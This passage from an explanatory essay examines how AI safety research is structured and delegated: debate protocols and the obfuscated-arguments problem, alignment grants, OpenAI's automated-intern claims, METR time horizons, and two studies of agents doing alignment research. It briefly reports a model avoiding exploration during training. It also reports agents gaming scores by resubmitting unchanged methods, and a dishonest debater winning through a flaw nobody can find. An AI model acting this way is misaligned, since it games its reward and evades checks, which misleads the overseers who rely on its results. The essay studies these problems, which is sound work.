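4. The company can tolerate some errors in the system's work.

The second claim fails if a dishonest debater can win. Suppose it defends a false result with a 100-step argument in which exactly one step is wrong. Its honest opponent knows there is an error, but neither debater can find it. If the judge accepts the argument because nobody has found a flaw, the dishonest debater wins, but if the judge rejects every long argument of this kind, honest debaters can't defend complicated truths. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

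The vague claim about honesty now leads to the much more precise question of whether there are rules of debate under which an honest debater can win without needing far more computing power than a dishonest one. A mathematician can work on this without knowing anything about AI companies.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras gave a partial answer in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater breaks a claim into steps, and the other estimates the probability that each step is true. The first can challenge any estimate it thinks is wrong. In the example, the second debater could give each of the 100 steps a probability of 99 per cent. If the doubts about the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the judge has a reason to reject the conclusion even though nobody has found the false step.

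The same small doubts could also undermine a true conclusion. The proof therefore assumes that an honest debater can find a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities are slightly wrong. This raises the new question of whether the problems that matter in AI research have such arguments. The work has produced a result and a more specific open question, but nobody could have reliably predicted when either would come.

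### If the top-level argument is wrong

Solving the debate problem won't make the system safe if another of the four claims fails. For example, a model might deliberately avoid trying honest strategies during training, so that training never rewards them. The first claim would then be false, however good the rules of debate were. A safety case can also leave out a danger, and completing every part of it wouldn't reveal the omission.

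Buhl and colleagues present their argument as a sketch and say only that solving the open problems could make it compelling. The team also proposes to examine other promising approaches in the same way, so its agenda doesn't depend entirely on debate. Under the fourth claim, the company uses the system where some errors are tolerable, which limits how honest the system must be for the argument to hold.

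This is a reasonable answer for a research agenda, although it doesn't protect all the work equally. Research on models that avoid exploring during training would be useful for many other training methods. If developers stopped using debate, a theorem about its rules would still be valid mathematics but would lose much of its value for safety. As with ARIA's tooling, a funder can ask how useful each part would be if the parts around it failed.

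In 2016, MIRI's reviewers undervalued two papers that later led to a better result. The sketch also helps with this problem by showing why an unimpressive theorem might matter before anyone has built on it, but only if the reviewer finds the larger argument plausible.

### Milestones in the grants themselves

The Institute's Alignment Project funds outside researchers. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the project awarded its first grants in February 2026, to 60 projects in eight countries, and planned a second round for that summer. More than £27 million was available, or about £450,000 per project if the first 60 received all of it. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that grant recipients are also offered computing power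 and continuing mentorship from the Institute's scientists.

Mentors can notice a dead end before it would appear in an annual report, as the research groups that adopted frequent meetings found. But a mentor's suggestions for a new direction don't replace a formal decision on whether a project should continue. Public descriptions of the grants focus on money, topics and partners, so outsiders have little basis for judging what result would lead the Institute to change or end a project.

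Private funders can also wait to ask for detailed plans. When Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research in 2025, it first asked applicants for an expression of interest of no more than 300 words. Researchers can then leave the timetable until the funder has shown interest, though they may still have to promise results before they know what is possible.

ARIA's cybersecurity call is more explicit about its terms, which differ for red and blue teams. The red team gets a service contract, with payments tied to deliverables in each cycle, while the blue teams get research grants and negotiate new targets as they learn. Output milestones are a fair basis for paying the red team because a competent team can promise to attack a component and report what it finds, whatever the outcome. A blue team looking for a proof can't honestly promise in advance that one exists.

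## Research tasks handed to AI agents

A researcher who hands a step of a project to an AI agent that writes code and runs experiments must define the step well enough to describe it in advance and check the result afterwards, as ARIA can with its red team's work. The record of which research tasks agents can do is therefore also evidence about which parts of research people can define in advance.

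An agent's failure is harder to interpret than its success, because the instruction may have been vague or the agent may not be capable enough yet. But success doesn't show that the step was worth doing, since an agent could have built the deception team's probe that only measures length.

### OpenAI's research intern

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced two goals with target dates. He thought it plausible that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. He added, "We may totally fail at this goal," according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

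On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that completes "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some of which would take an experienced person several days. The definition doesn't specify how many such tasks the system must complete, how often it may fail or how much direction it may receive, so agents that finished a handful of three-day tasks with a lot of help would arguably satisfy it.

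The company also published measurements from its research organisation:

- By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.
- The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices.
- The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025.
- Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.
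- High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the first figure as three days of research output, but the figure measures running time. Four agents that each spend two hours on a dead end would add a full workday to it. OpenAI acknowledges that the rise in experiments partly reflects its larger supply of computing power. KultureGeek's *OpenAI affirme disposer d'un stagiaire de recherche automatisé* objects that such figures measure activity rather than reproducible discoveries or improvements that researchers build into a model.

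The intervention rate is more informative. It is compatible with the definition, which allows human direction, but it covers tasks of a day or less, while the definition includes tasks of several days. OpenAI also reports that agents succeeded more often as the year went on. It used an AI classifier to judge success and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably include many of the hardest to check.

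The planning figure is weaker evidence than it looks because OpenAI measured how much text agents produced. A decision to drop an experiment takes one sentence, while its code may run to thousands of lines. But OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

If agents mostly speed up coding and running experiments, the whole project speeds up much less than those tasks do. Suppose these tasks take 60 per cent of a project's time, and deciding what to do and interpreting the results take 40 per cent. Making the first part ten times faster cuts the total time to 46 per cent of the original, so the project goes a little over twice as fast. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its figures.

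Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for setting the goal, writing the definition, taking the measurements and publishing the grade itself. OpenAI could have addressed this by choosing, say, 50 tasks in October 2025, setting a minimum success rate and a maximum number of interventions, and asking outsiders to grade the results. It still has time to do this for its next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and work with less supervision. In 2025 Altman said that OpenAI would "define what that means", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, but the September announcement doesn't include a test. The disbanded Superalignment team had wanted to mostly finish a similar system for alignment research by mid-2026.

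### Tasks with a checkable end

The best-known outside measure of what agents can do is the *time horizon*, which the research organisation METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time people needed. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the predicted chance of success is 50 per cent. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with an uncertainty range from under two hours to more than twenty.

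METR measures time horizons using only tasks with checkable results. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR runs each task six times per model, or about 1,000 runs in all, and scores them automatically. The instructions must also be complete enough for a person or an agent to follow without knowing anything else about the project. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when METR scores their work as a whole instead of by an automatic test. The time horizon therefore indicates the length of the tasks that agents can handle once somebody has defined them.

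METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. In a long task, such as debugging a complicated system, each step makes sense only in light of the earlier ones. Breaking a project into smaller tasks can therefore bring it within an agent's reach. If a project has ten steps and an agent has a 50 per cent chance of completing each, the chance of getting all ten right with no checking is about one in a thousand. If someone can check each step and have the agent retry the failures, the agent will need an average of 20 attempts in total to finish the project.

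An agent's failures are only partly a matter of luck. On tasks about as long as its time horizon, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third and always failed on another third. Retrying would help only with the rest. For the tasks that always fail, someone has to divide the step differently or do it themselves.

### The same model with and without a target

Two studies from mid-2026 gave research tasks to agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave the agents problems with a numerical target, while Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave them open questions.

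| | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reduce one of ten known alignment failures | Answer the question behind an unpublished paper |
| Who chose the measure of success | The researchers, beforehand | The agent, within the question |
| Time | Up to 48 hours, with five agents per failure | Six days |
| Feedback during the work | A score for each method tried | Written reviews from AI systems |
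| Final judge | Tests the agents hadn't seen | The original paper's authors |
| Result | Improvement on all ten failures | Both papers rejected |

Chen and colleagues chose three to five benchmarks (standard tests) for each of ten failures, including deception and *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs. An agent proposed a way to train a small model, trained it for about half an hour on one processor, saw the score and tried again.

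The score was based on the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed on each benchmark. It was the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closed 60, 60 and 0 per cent of the gaps would have an ordinary average of 40 per cent but a score of zero, so the agents had to improve on every benchmark.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents hadn't been told about. The methods Chen and colleagues selected worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests, so their success depended partly on people choosing several good measures.

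Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. If 150 equally good methods were scored with a typical random error of two points, the top score would be about five points too high.

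Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, so the agents didn't seem to need a person to tell them where to start once the target was fixed.

The agents needed supervision. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Someone who delegates a step therefore needs a check that the agent can't pass by resubmitting the same method, such as a final test on new cases.

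Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents two research questions. The first was whether people can separate and control a language model's personality traits by altering its weights. The second was how to raise an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate because the data have changed. Each agent had $3,000 to spend on AI use, plus processors for experiments. The original authors reviewed the papers as they would a conference submission and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6.

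The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. Nine of the eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' first hypotheses resembled those the original authors had started with.

The agent working on the alarm got disappointing early results. It tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that a model's internal workings provided no useful signal. One of the original authors called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since the failure of a few signals doesn't rule out the others.

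Checkpoints made little difference. After trial runs in which agents settled on an approach too soon, Kirgis and colleagues barred them from writing the paper during the first 48 hours, though another AI agent could waive the restriction. The agent studying personality traits planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The agents also had AI systems review their drafts. Their own reviewer was right never to recommend acceptance, but both agents only added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have started again.

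These reviews raised many of the same objections as the human experts but buried the serious ones among minor complaints. Both papers were poor, so the study can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether the first model or its software had caused the mistakes. The new agent found more realistic data but made most of the same mistakes. It also spent its entire $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

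The study covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had failed. The study didn't give human researchers the same question and six days, so the agents' work was compared with work that had taken months. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent.

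### What a team can delegate

Current evidence suggests that carrying out research divides well into tasks for agents, but that choosing the question and judging the result divide less well. The two studies set different standards, since improving on an untrained model is easier than writing a paper for a leading conference. But both used the same model, so its general ability can't explain the difference in results.

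Agents proposed reasonable ideas in both studies, so the line isn't simply between having ideas and doing the work. Chen and colleagues' agents could drop a bad idea as soon as they saw its score, whereas Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide whether a negative result meant the idea was wrong or the experiment was too small. Experienced people also find this hard. MIRI in 2020 and Wentworth in 2024 couldn't tell whether their theory or its execution had failed.

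The deception team's month 14 question is whether the probe works on unfamiliar kinds of deception. The team could give this question to an agent after writing down the test. Choosing a good test is the harder part, and it determines whether the answer is useful. The last question, what a developer could safely rely on the probe for, has no score.

Mistakes in judging results matter especially in safety research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, argues that automated research could look convincing yet contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent tries to sabotage it. Developers would then be wrongly confident that their next system was safe. The failures of Kirgis and colleagues' agents were much less dangerous because experts could easily reject the papers they produced.

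### Checking the record again

Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from the company's internal records. Chen and Kirchner have ties to Anthropic and studied its models, but the team published its code and benchmarks, so others can repeat the main experiments. Outsiders can't repeat one of the most striking experiments, because it used an early version of Opus 4.8 that only Anthropic has. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for that version, and the resulting model scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, against 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released.

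Such results also go out of date quickly. METR's estimates of time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months to January 2026, and by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study with newer models and more papers. A research team can do the same on a small scale. It can save a few steps that agents have failed, along with the instructions and checks, and test new models on them every few months. For steps that need judgement, the team will also have to keep paying an expert to read the results.
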